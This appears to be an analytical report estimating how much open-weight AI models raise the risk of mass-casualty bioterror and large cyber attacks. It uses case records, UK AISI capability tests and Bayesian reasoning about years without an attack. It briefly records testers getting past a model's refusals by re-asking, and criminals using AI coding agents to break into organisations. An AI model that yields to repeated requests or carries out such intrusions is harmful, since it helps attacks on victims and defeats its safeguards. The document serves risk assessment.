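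Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to measure, because the transfers appear on public ledgers and analysts can add them up. In 2025, thieves took 2.9 billion dollars in nearly 150 attacks, according to figures from TRM Labs in The Korea Times. The Bybit theft accounted for about half of that, and the other attacks averaged roughly 9 million dollars each. Losses were even more concentrated in 2026, when the Binance theft was more than double all the year's other hacks combined up to that point, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026).

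The largest thefts give a rough idea of how quickly thefts become rarer as they get larger. Crypto Valley Journal lists six of at least 500 million dollars, including the Binance and Bybit thefts, and only the Binance theft exceeded 5 billion. Raising the threshold tenfold thus makes thefts six times rarer. For deaths in terrorist attacks, the power law that Clauset and colleagues fitted gives a figure of about 24 times. When a tenfold increase in size makes attacks less than ten times rarer, larger attacks contribute more to expected losses than smaller ones. The estimate for thefts rests on only six cases, and before October 2026 no theft on the list would have exceeded 5 billion dollars.

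Most of the damage from cybercrime seems to come from smaller attacks. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of 500 billion dollars a year for global cyber harm, with a 90 percent interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. The seven attacks in the table cost about 30 billion dollars over ten years, or 3 billion a year, which is less than 1 percent of the central estimate and 3 percent of the low end of the interval.

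Such totals are very uncertain. The 500 billion includes spending on defence. Știrile ProTV's *Dacă această infracțiune ar fi o țară, ar fi a treia economie* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re cites a Statista estimate of 14 trillion in global losses for 2026, 28 times as much. But a larger total would make the seven attacks an even smaller share of it. AI could therefore add a great deal of harm without adding any very large attacks. Munich Re found that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, rose by 50 percent in 2025, and that most cyber incidents hit small firms.

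### Deaths

One of the clearest official links between a cyber attack and a death comes from King's College Hospital in London. In June 2025 the hospital said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the previous year's ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The hospital's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a test result because of the attack.

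German prosecutors investigated a similar case in 2020, after ransomware disabled a hospital in Düsseldorf and a critically ill woman died when an ambulance had to take her to another city. They could not establish that the delay had caused her death. Usually nobody investigates whether an attack caused a death. An Oregon Legislature document describes an attack that rerouted ambulances and delayed emergency services at numerous locations, but it mentions no deaths.

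The true number of deaths is probably higher than the official one. Health-policy researchers at the University of Minnesota compared death rates among patients in American hospitals during ransomware attacks with rates at other times and other hospitals. They estimated in 2023 that the attacks had killed between 42 and 67 elderly or disabled patients on Medicare insurance from 2016 to 2021. These deaths were spread over many attacks, and the researchers couldn't say which patients would otherwise have lived, so a search for a single attack with ten named victims would miss them.

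### What people can measure in cyber and must imagine in biology

Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attacks people attempt each year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm that a successful attack does. An attacker has to complete a series of steps, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of getting past each one. If there are four steps and attackers get past each one half the time, one attempt in sixteen succeeds, and a model that helps with even one step raises that fraction.

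In cyber, researchers can check and correct these numbers using reports of real breaches and tests that record how far a model gets in a simulated network. For biology, Anterola and colleagues write that "none of the three is observable". Researchers have to ask experts how likely a hypothetical person would be to complete a step that almost nobody has attempted, and they can't test the answers against attacks that haven't happened. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum danger threshold for cyber but conclude that they can't yet set one for biology.

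The contrast is real but less sharp in practice. The researchers acknowledge that most of the values in their own cyber model are their judgments. When they vary the success rates of just two steps within plausible limits, the overall chance of success in one illustration moves from about 5 to 12 percent. The simulated networks are also easier to attack than real ones because nobody is defending them.

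More importantly, the plentiful data are about ordinary break-ins. Very few break-ins lead to billion-dollar losses, and whether one does may depend on how many other companies rely on the victim, as they did on CDK, or how much money the victim can move in twenty minutes, as at Binance. Neither factor measures the attacker's skill. For very large attacks, the evidence is again a short list of unusual cases, though longer than the list for biology.

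### The open-weight lag on cyber tasks

UK AISI based its July 2026 estimate of the four-to-seven-month lag on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months before it. UK AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

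No version of Claude Opus that Anterola and colleagues list had completed the simulated attack. The first models to complete it were two closed models of April 2026, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one that could complete the attack would have appeared between August and November 2026. UK AISI warns against assuming that the gap will hold, because its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump that closed models made in April. UK AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

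However, open models are already cheap and compliant. UK AISI paid about $85 for one long run of the simulated attack with Claude Opus, and estimated that a similar run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. An attacker who can afford many attempts may prefer a weaker model that costs a seventieth as much.

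### Which models attackers have used

IBM counted AI as playing a part in one in four malicious breaches in its 2026 study, mostly through faked voices or video and AI-enabled malware. IT-Online reports that the share was 56 percent higher than a year earlier. These figures don't separate open-weight models from closed ones, so the two kinds can only be compared through individual cases.

The best-documented operations involved closed models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets. It said Claude did most of the work and a few of the break-ins succeeded. The Hugging Face hack also involved closed models, though no human attacker directed the agents.

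Attackers have used open-weight models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that attackers had sent government officials malware that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to write its commands. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. A month later the security company ESET found ransomware built around OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, but it was a prototype made by researchers at New York University.

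At least one attacker seems to have used both closed and open-weight models. Amazon reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. An independent researcher who examined the attacker's server found signs of Claude and of DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight. None of these operations is known to have caused losses close to a billion dollars.

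The Binance attack is the only very large one in which AI clearly had a role. Binance reported that the attackers used one of its internal AI tools to get from one employee's computer to those of two engineers, according to The Block and Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026). Nobody has said publicly which model the tool ran on, so it may have been open-weight or closed. Either way, the attackers may have gained more from the access Binance had given the tool than from any skill the model added.

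The larger number of closed-model cases is weak evidence that attackers prefer closed models, because the use of open-weight models is harder to detect. Anthropic found both of its cases by monitoring its own customers. The Ukrainian team could identify Qwen because the malware sent its requests to Hugging Face's online service, and the researcher could identify DeepSeek because the attacker left a server exposed.

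## By how much might capable open models raise the rate?

A year without an attack counts against a warning only if the warning implied that an attack that year was fairly likely. Most people who have estimated the risk haven't implied that. They tend to put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.1 to 0.3 percent a year without much help from AI, and at 0.6 to 1.5 percent a year if AI helps amateurs a great deal. Even at 1.5 percent a year, such an epidemic would happen only about once every 70 years on average.

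These estimates leave out chemical and cyber attacks. They also count only epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, whereas the threshold for a mass-casualty attack is ten deaths. Most of them are about what AI can do, whether or not anyone can download the weights.

### A model with six numbers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti estimates how often a "lone wolf" might start an epidemic. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. He defines a lone wolf as one to five people who make a virus that can spread, without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation. He counts an epidemic only if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. These definitions would exclude Aum Shinrikyo, because more than five of its members worked on its weapons, and they would also exclude the anthrax letters. The total risk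 from biological weapons should therefore be higher than his estimate.

The model multiplies six numbers. Four of them differ between groups of people, and the arrows show what changes if AI gives substantial help.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
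| Share of those who would also succeed outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Laboratory success means making a known virus about as complex as influenza, with working equipment and no police interference. Experts disagree strongly about how hard this is. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even people with biology PhDs would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought that most novices could manage with online resources. His percentages also allow for most people giving up within months.

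Operational success covers getting the materials, running a laboratory and avoiding detection. In the University of Maryland's data, 45 percent of attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon worked, but only 21 percent of those by individuals who wanted a biological one. Righetti thinks people who have already made a virus would do better than average, since they are probably unusually capable. (His tables label this row as the share "caught or stopped", and elsewhere he gives graduates 33 or 50 percent. A success rate of 26 percent comes closest to reproducing his results.)

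The number of people who would try is the hardest to estimate. Righetti found about two cases in 30 years of someone with a science degree who might have used an epidemic virus if they could, or 0.01 per million graduates a year. The rate of attempts by Americans to assassinate their president is about 0.1 per million. Surveyed experts gave much higher figures, up to 100 per million for biology PhDs, but Righetti suspects some misread the question. Public records also miss some plots, and his interviewees believe this is true of plots involving the poison ricin.

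The other two numbers are the same for everyone. Righetti estimates that a released virus has about a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic. He rounds this up from 16 percent, which he gets by multiplying a 40 percent chance that at least one known design could cause an epidemic, a 50 percent chance that the attacker picks the right one, and an 80 percent chance that it then spreads widely. He assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, based on the record of natural epidemics.

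Multiplying the round numbers gives roughly the baseline. About 20,000 biology PhDs could carry out an attack, and if 0.3 per million try each year, the annual chance that one of them attacks is 0.6 percent. The graduates add 0.16 percentage points and everyone else 0.05, for a total of about 0.8 percent. A fifth of those attacks would become epidemics, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.16 percent a year. Righetti let all the numbers vary within plausible ranges in 100,000 simulations and got 0.15 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 1.4 percent.

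### What changes with AI help

Righetti's main AI scenario assumes that models pass two tests. In a randomised trial, access to AI would have to add 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. Graduates using AI would also have to write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams using only the internet scored 3.5.

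If models pass both tests, the estimated annual chance rises to 1.0 percent, with an interval from 0.15 to 13 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. If AI or another technology could also help people find a more dangerous virus, the annual chance would rise to just 1.3 percent, but expected deaths would reach 52,000 a year.

AI help also changes who the likely attacker is. On the round numbers, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the baseline risk. With AI help, their share falls to a fifth, and graduates, who are far more numerous, account for about 60 percent.

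Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many graduates and other people would try if AI made success more likely. Without that doubling, the same arithmetic gives about 0.7 percent a year instead of 1.1. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. Expected deaths in the model also rise much more when two inputs change together than when only one does. They stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only the number who try rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

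Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own numbers. Their medians were 0.1 percent a year at baseline (interval 0.01 to 1 percent) and 0.6 percent with AI help (interval 0.1 to 3.3 percent). GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* web page gives 0.1 and 0.6 percent as the main result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered. Even so, some pairs of reviewers gave ranges for the same number that didn't overlap.

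These rates need two adjustments before they can be compared with a quiet year. First, 0.15 and 1.0 percent are the medians of the simulations. The true rate could be ten percentage points higher but can't be below zero, so the average is higher than the median. If the uncertainty follows a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the averages are about 0.35 and 2.6 percent, and these are better guides to the chance of an epidemic next year.

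The other is that some attacks would fail to become epidemics but still kill ten people. The model implies that the chance of a lone actor releasing a virus at all is about 1 percent a year without AI help and about 5 percent with it. The chance of a mass-casualty attack by this route should therefore be between 0.15 and 1 percent a year without AI help, and between 1 and 5 percent with it.

### What surveyed experts expect

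A 2025 survey produced somewhat higher rates for a larger event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

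This epidemic is ten times deadlier than Righetti's minimum, but anyone could cause it, including a state, and it may not have to be an attack. The institute's follow-up survey counted laboratory accidents as human-caused. If the first survey did the same, the rate of deliberate epidemics would be lower than 0.3 percent.

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's closed model o3 had matched them by April 2025. Some open-weight models have probably done so since, given how quickly open models have followed closed ones.

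The institute ran a follow-up survey of 77 experts and superforecasters after o3's result, and their median estimate of the risk was still 0.3 percent, not 1.5 percent (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The sample was different, and the event was slightly broader, since an outbreak that did a trillion dollars of damage also counted. But if forecasters had thought the test result made an epidemic five times as likely, the median should have gone up.

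They gave more weight to laboratory evidence. The median forecast fell to 0.2 percent after participants learned that a trial with mid-2025 models had found no significant benefit to novices. They also gave forecasts for different results of a later trial with better models. The median was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7 percent if a quarter did, and 1.3 percent if half did. In these forecasts, a tenfold rise in success makes an epidemic only about four times as likely, which fits Righetti's view that other obstacles would remain.

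The medians don't show how much the participants disagreed. In the first round of the follow-up, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high.

### The effect of releasing the weights

Righetti estimates the risk without safeguards, which suits open-weight models fairly well. But he compares more capable AI with less capable AI, so his estimate doesn't measure how much the risk would change if equally capable models existed only in closed form.

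The 2025 survey is slightly more relevant. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if governments required the best models to stay closed, with protections against users tricking them into helping, and required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The drop reflects all these measures together, so it doesn't show how much keeping the weights closed would reduce the risk on its own.

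The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tries to isolate the effect of release. He estimates that there would be perhaps 100,000 more expected deaths a year in a world with dangerous open-weight models than in one where only closed models have the same ability and companies guard them well. "Dangerous" here means that a model could significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological weapons. In 2025 he thought it quite plausible, perhaps 35 percent likely, that o3 had reached that level.

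Greenblatt thinks open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by "somewhat more than 0.1%". He puts COVID's death toll at about 30 million, so a rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Expected deaths would reach 100,000 a year only if the rise were about 0.33 points or some of the pandemics were much deadlier. He calls the estimate very uncertain, and one reader replied that 0.1% seemed too low.

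Greenblatt estimates a smaller increase in probability than Righetti does, but his expected death toll is much higher. Righetti considers epidemics that kill 2.5 million people on average, and Greenblatt has in mind ones that kill twelve times as many. Because Greenblatt's increase in probability is smaller, a year without such an epidemic is weaker evidence against his estimate than against Righetti's.

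Greenblatt thinks open models at this level would probably do more good than harm overall, because they would help outside researchers reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which worries him more. He isn't using the number to argue for a ban.

### Reasons to expect little or no increase

All these estimates assume that AI gives attackers substantial help, and sceptics doubt that it has done so yet. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published research and concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk. (Several of them work for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral.) They describe a biological attack as a chain that starts with an intention, an idea and a design, and ends with growing, testing and spreading a living organism. A chatbot mostly helps with information, which matters early in the chain, but an attacker still needs materials,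 equipment and practical skill.

The reviewed experiments found that chatbots gave little help, even with information. RAND had 45 people plan attacks in teams, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with only the internet. The chatbot teams' plans did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biology PhDs, and also found no significant uplift from GPT-4. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't give enough detail to tell whether it was more than chance. An earlier study with students was more alarming, but it had no internet-only group, so it couldn't show that the chatbot added anything.

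This evidence is now old, since GPT-4 and Claude 3 date from 2023 and early 2024, well before DeepSeek-R1. Small studies can also miss a moderate effect, and Peppin and colleagues accept that future models might behave differently. Their review gives good reason to doubt that models of that period raised the rate, but it can't show whether the open models of 2026 do.

Their wider argument, that researchers should study the whole chain, is better supported. When Righetti did so, he found that better laboratory skills alone had a limited effect. The two sides are also closer than one might expect on how many people could already carry out an attack. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials. Righetti's figure is 89,000, with an interval from 23,000 to 405,000. They disagree mostly about whether AI will add many more.

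Another sceptical argument is that attacks have stayed rare even though making a virus has become easier over the past few decades, as methods have improved and instructions have spread online. If lack of skill were the main thing holding attackers back, biological attacks should have become more common, but the Maryland data show a general decline in CBRN events since about 2000.

Perhaps few people want to start an epidemic, since bombs are easier to use and a contagious disease would endanger the attacker's own side. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. People also rarely carry out the cheap, destructive attacks already open to them. The security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for film-style terrorist plots, which produced plenty of ideas that nobody seems to have used. Greenblatt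 agrees that the small number of would-be bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially.

The record rules out high rates. If lone actors had released engineered viruses at 15 percent a year or more, the chance of none in 20 years would be 5 percent or less. But at Righetti's baseline of about 1 percent a year, that chance is 82 percent, so he and the sceptics would both expect the record we have. The record also comes from a period when most people who could make a virus were trained biologists with careers to lose. If AI gave the same ability to millions of other people, a few of them might be more willing to use it. Righetti's interviewees add that lone attackers may have fewer people they want to protect, and that some extremist ideologies welcome mass death.

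### How good are forecasts like these?

Forecasters in the 2000s seem to have overestimated this kind of danger. Righetti reports that in a survey published by the American senator Richard Lugar in 2005, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50 percent. No catastrophe followed, but insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, so the forecast came true if it covered any CBRN attack. Either way, one outcome can't show that a 50 percent forecast was wrong. But Mohtadi and Murshid also expected another attack on the scale of the Tokyo subway attack by 2009, and it didn't happen.

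Recent forecasters expected AI's progress on the virology test at least five years too late, but they overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with AI would succeed in the trial, and 5 percent did. Virologists, who expected 40 percent, were further off than superforecasters, who expected 16 percent.

That is some reason to give more weight to superforecasters when they disagree with specialists, though one trial is weak evidence. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from both groups for a future period of heightened danger. The superforecasters' answers imply about a 0.08 percent chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills at least 1 percent of humanity, and the specialists' answers imply about 0.6 percent. The superforecasters think that period would roughly double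 a person's yearly risk of dying from an engineered pathogen, while the specialists think it would multiply the risk by six.

There is no agreed way to choose between these estimates. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find no consensus on how to model AI risks and note that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts. Epidemics of this kind are also too rare for anyone to check the forecasts' accuracy soon. The safest approach is to compare the absence of mass-casualty attacks with what several rates would predict, including a rate with no increase, which represents the sceptics' view.

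The table gives the main estimates, with 90 percent intervals in brackets where the forecasters supplied them.

| Estimate | Event | Assumed AI ability | Baseline, per year | Raised, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone-actor epidemic, over 10,000 deaths | 10 points more graduates can make influenza, and AI helps write adequate attack plans | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | Same | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
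| Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | Matches top virologists on a written test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, follow-up survey | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | A quarter of novices with AI complete core laboratory tasks, against 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Greenblatt | Pandemic like COVID-19 | Open-weight models significantly help amateurs | not given | baseline plus somewhat more than 0.1 points |

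## How far should one or two quiet years move an estimate?

Suppose someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that open-weight models had raised the rate of mass-casualty attacks from one every ten years to one a year. After two years without an attack, that person should lower the 50 percent to about 14 percent, because about two attacks would be expected in that time if the rate had risen that much. If the claim were only that the yearly chance of an epidemic had risen from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, as in Righetti's main scenario, the same two years should lower the 50 percent to 49.6 percent, because an epidemic would be unlikely in that time even if the claim were true.

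### From a quiet period to a new probability

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1. To update, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the other is:

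new odds = old odds × (chance of a quiet period at the raised rate ÷ chance of a quiet period at the unchanged rate)

The Poisson model supplies the two chances. It assumes that attacks happen independently and at a constant average rate of *r* a year. Divide a period of *T* years into a very large number of slices, *n*, each with a tiny chance *rT*/*n* of containing an attack. The chance that every slice is empty is (1 − *rT*/*n*) to the power *n*, which approaches exp(−*rT*) as the slices shrink. (Here exp(*x*) means the number e, about 2.718, to the power *x*.)

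If the unchanged rate is *r*₀ attacks a year and the raised rate is *r*₁, the likelihood ratio for a quiet period of *T* years is exp(−*r*₁*T*) ÷ exp(−*r*₀*T*). This simplifies to exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₀)*T*), which depends on the rates only through their difference. A quiet period is therefore equally strong evidence against a rise from 0 to 0.01 attacks a year and a rise from 0.20 to 0.21.

Righetti's median estimates are 0.0015 epidemics a year without AI help and 0.010 with it. Over two years the difference comes to 0.017 expected epidemics, so two years without an epidemic are exp(−0.017), or 0.983, times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who gave the higher rate a 50 percent chance beforehand would now give it 49.6 percent. Bringing that down to 9 percent would require evidence of 10 to 1 against the higher rate, or about 270 years without an epidemic.

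Two quiet years can noticeably change an estimate for a more frequent kind of attack. Mass-casualty chemical attacks have happened roughly once every ten years, excluding doubtful cases. If a claim that the rate has tripled to 0.3 a year starts at 50 percent probability, two quiet years multiply its odds by 0.67 and lower the probability to 40 percent. For a claim that the rate has risen to one a year, the factor is 0.165, and 50 percent becomes 14 percent. Both claims are illustrations, not published forecasts.

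| Rates compared, per year | Factor for two quiet years | 50% becomes, after one year | 50% becomes, after two years | Quiet years needed for 10-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 and 0.010 (Righetti's median estimates for epidemics) | 0.983 | 49.8% | 49.6% | about 270 |
| 0.0035 and 0.026 (the averages his ranges imply) | 0.956 | 49.4% | 48.9% | about 100 |
| 0.01 and 0.05 (any release of a virus by a lone actor in his model) | 0.923 | 49.0% | 48.0% | about 58 |
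| 0.1 and 0.3 (illustration) | 0.670 | 45.0% | 40.1% | about 12 |
| 0.1 and 1 (illustration) | 0.165 | 28.9% | 14.2% | about 2.6 |

So two quiet years are strong evidence against predictions of a high risk of attack, but almost no evidence against predictions of a low one. The third row is probably the fairest reading of Righetti's model for mass-casualty attacks, because a virus could kill ten people without starting an epidemic. In that row, two quiet years lower an estimate of 50 percent only to 48 percent.

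Real attacks don't fit the Poisson model exactly, and the main differences make a quiet period weaker evidence. Attacks cluster, since a group that succeeds once often tries again. If attacks always came in pairs, there would be half as many independent starts, and the factor for the tripled rate would be 0.82 instead of 0.67. Any delay between a release and an attack would also weaken the evidence, because the release could not have led to an attack during the first part of the two years.

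### When nobody knows which model the attackers used

The evidence is only that nobody has publicly traced an attack to an open-weight model. The formula still works if investigators would trace every such attack. The extra attacks follow a Poisson process with rate *r*₁ − *r*₀, so the chance of seeing none is again exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₀)*T*). If investigators would trace only half of them, the exponent halves.

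Very large cyber attacks happened about once every two years before DeepSeek-R1, and then three happened in 22 months. Suppose the claim is that open models doubled the rate to one a year. If investigators could always tell which model the attackers had used, and none of the three attacks had involved an open one, the odds that the claim is true would be multiplied by exp(−0.5 × 1.83), or 0.40. That would lower an estimate of 50 percent to 29 percent.

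But if nobody can tell, we have only the total count, and three attacks are more probable at the doubled rate. Observing *k* attacks multiplies the likelihood ratio by (*r*₁/*r*₀) to the power *k*. Here that is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which turns 0.40 into 3.2 and raises 50 percent to 76 percent. The same 22 months can therefore count for or against the claim, depending on how well investigators can trace models. The 76 percent is too high, because it ignores other explanations for the cluster, such as the growing sums that cryptocurrency exchanges hold. Even so, for cyber, "no attack traced to an open model" is much weaker evidence than it appears.

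### What two years can rule out

Another approach is to find the rates that would make the quiet surprising. The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for this. If an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range for its probability is approximately 3/*n*. The rule uses 3 because exp(−3) is almost exactly 5 percent. For a yearly rate, the bound is 3 divided by the number of quiet years.

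Two quiet years are therefore consistent with a rate of up to 1.5 attacks a year, and one quiet year with up to three. A rate of 1.5 a year is about nine times the historical rate of mass-casualty chemical attacks if all eight recorded cases count, and about 15 times if the doubtful ones don't. Lowering the upper bound to 1 percent a year would take 300 quiet years.

The rule of three is most familiar from medicine. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without monitoring equipment and sees no cardiac arrests in six months. The risk is evidently low, but by the rule it could still be as high as 3 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says reviewers who find no harm should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

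Counting each download as a trial, instead of each year, doesn't lower the bound on attacks per year, because it splits the same two years into more trials without adding information about the total. If people had downloaded open models ten million times in two years without an attack, the rule of three would bound the risk at three in ten million per download. At five million downloads a year, that is still 1.5 attacks a year. Counting downloads could help only if one could identify and count the dangerous downloaders.

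The bound of 1.5 is also easy to misuse as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a standard example about a dye that radiologists inject into patients. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8 percent, twelve times the old dye's. But nobody who knew the old dye's rate would have thought a risk that high very likely before the new dye was tried.

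Winkler and colleagues also show that a "cautious" bound can make a danger look smaller. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's bound as the test's false-positive rate overstated that rate and gave a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder. Their full calculation, which used what experts knew about the test, gave 5.3 percent.

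### How much the earlier record should count

People who think about attack rates usually have a range of values in mind, not just two. They can express that range as a gamma distribution, a curve over all possible rates that is set by two numbers, *a* and *b*. Using this curve is equivalent to having seen *a* attacks in *b* years, and its mean is *a*/*b*. After *k* more attacks in *T* more years, *a* becomes *a* + *k* and *b* becomes *b* + *T*.

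Suppose there were two attacks in 30 years, a mean of 0.067 a year. Two more years without an attack would make that two in 32 years and lower the mean by about 6 percent, to 0.0625. For the biological record of one attack in 48 years, two more quiet years would lower the mean from 0.021 to 0.020.

This calculation assumes that the old record is still a good guide, which people worried about open models deny. Someone who thinks AI has made the past nearly irrelevant might keep the same mean but give the record the weight of three years instead of thirty, as if there had been 0.2 attacks in three years. Two quiet years would then lower the mean from 0.067 to 0.04 attacks a year, a fall of 40 percent. The less weight someone gives the old record, the more either quiet years or an attack will change their estimate. One attack in those two years would raise this person's estimate to 0.24 a year,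 compared with 0.094 for someone who trusts the old record.

Winkler and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the dye example. They gave their knowledge of the old dye the weight of 28 patients, so the 167 patients without a reaction outweighed it about six to one, and the estimated risk fell from 0.15 to 0.022 percent. They also tried several standard starting assumptions meant to be neutral. These give very different answers when no events have happened, so none is neutral. The starting assumption has to come from knowledge of the subject, and analysts should state what they assumed.

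Applying the same reasoning to Righetti's full range rather than his medians gives a slightly larger effect. He puts the chance of an epidemic with AI help at between 0.15 and 13 percent a year. Two quiet years count little against the bottom of that range but noticeably against the top. If the range follows a log-normal curve, the quiet years lower its median from 1.0 to about 0.94 percent and its average from about 2.6 to 2.2 percent. The average falls more because the highest rates contribute most to it.

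### Why expected harm can be large when most years are empty

Insurers often model disasters with a compound Poisson process. Events arrive at random, each causes a loss of random size, and the total loss is the sum. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this model for AI catastrophes. If the size of each loss doesn't depend on how many events occur, the expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event.

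If an epidemic has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year and would kill 2.5 million people on average, the expected toll is 25,000 deaths a year. (Righetti's own figure is lower, 14,000, apparently because he reports the median of his simulations.) The expected toll over two years is 50,000, but there is a 98 percent chance that nobody dies in that time. It would take 69 years for the chance of at least one epidemic to exceed 50 percent. An estimate based only on the deaths in a typical two-year period would therefore be zero.

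A period without an epidemic also gives no information about how bad an epidemic would be. Greenblatt, for example, assumes a death toll twelve times as high as Righetti's. Two quiet years can slightly lower either person's estimate of how often such epidemics happen, but they can't help us decide which death toll is right.

Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of judging future risks only by past ones the "Lucretius problem". They propose having some people write detailed scenarios of disasters that haven't happened, and having insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Such estimates can't be checked against actual losses, and an imagined scenario can seem more probable the more detail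 it contains. Carpenter and colleagues want different people to write the scenarios and estimate the risks, partly to limit this effect.

A historical average can underestimate the true average, as it appears to for deaths in war. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. They fitted a curve to the largest conflicts and estimated that the true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the recorded average, because the record contains too few of the worst cases. Many of the casualty figures are little better than guesses, but they found the results held even if a third of the conflicts were missing.

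### Two cases where researchers have tested long quiet periods

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, more than five times as many as the next deadliest attack in the RAND-MIPT terrorism database. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested whether an attack that large was a statistical outlier. They removed the New York attack from a set of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, then repeatedly drew random samples from the rest. For each sample, they fitted a curve to the larger attacks and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the period would kill 2,749 people or more.

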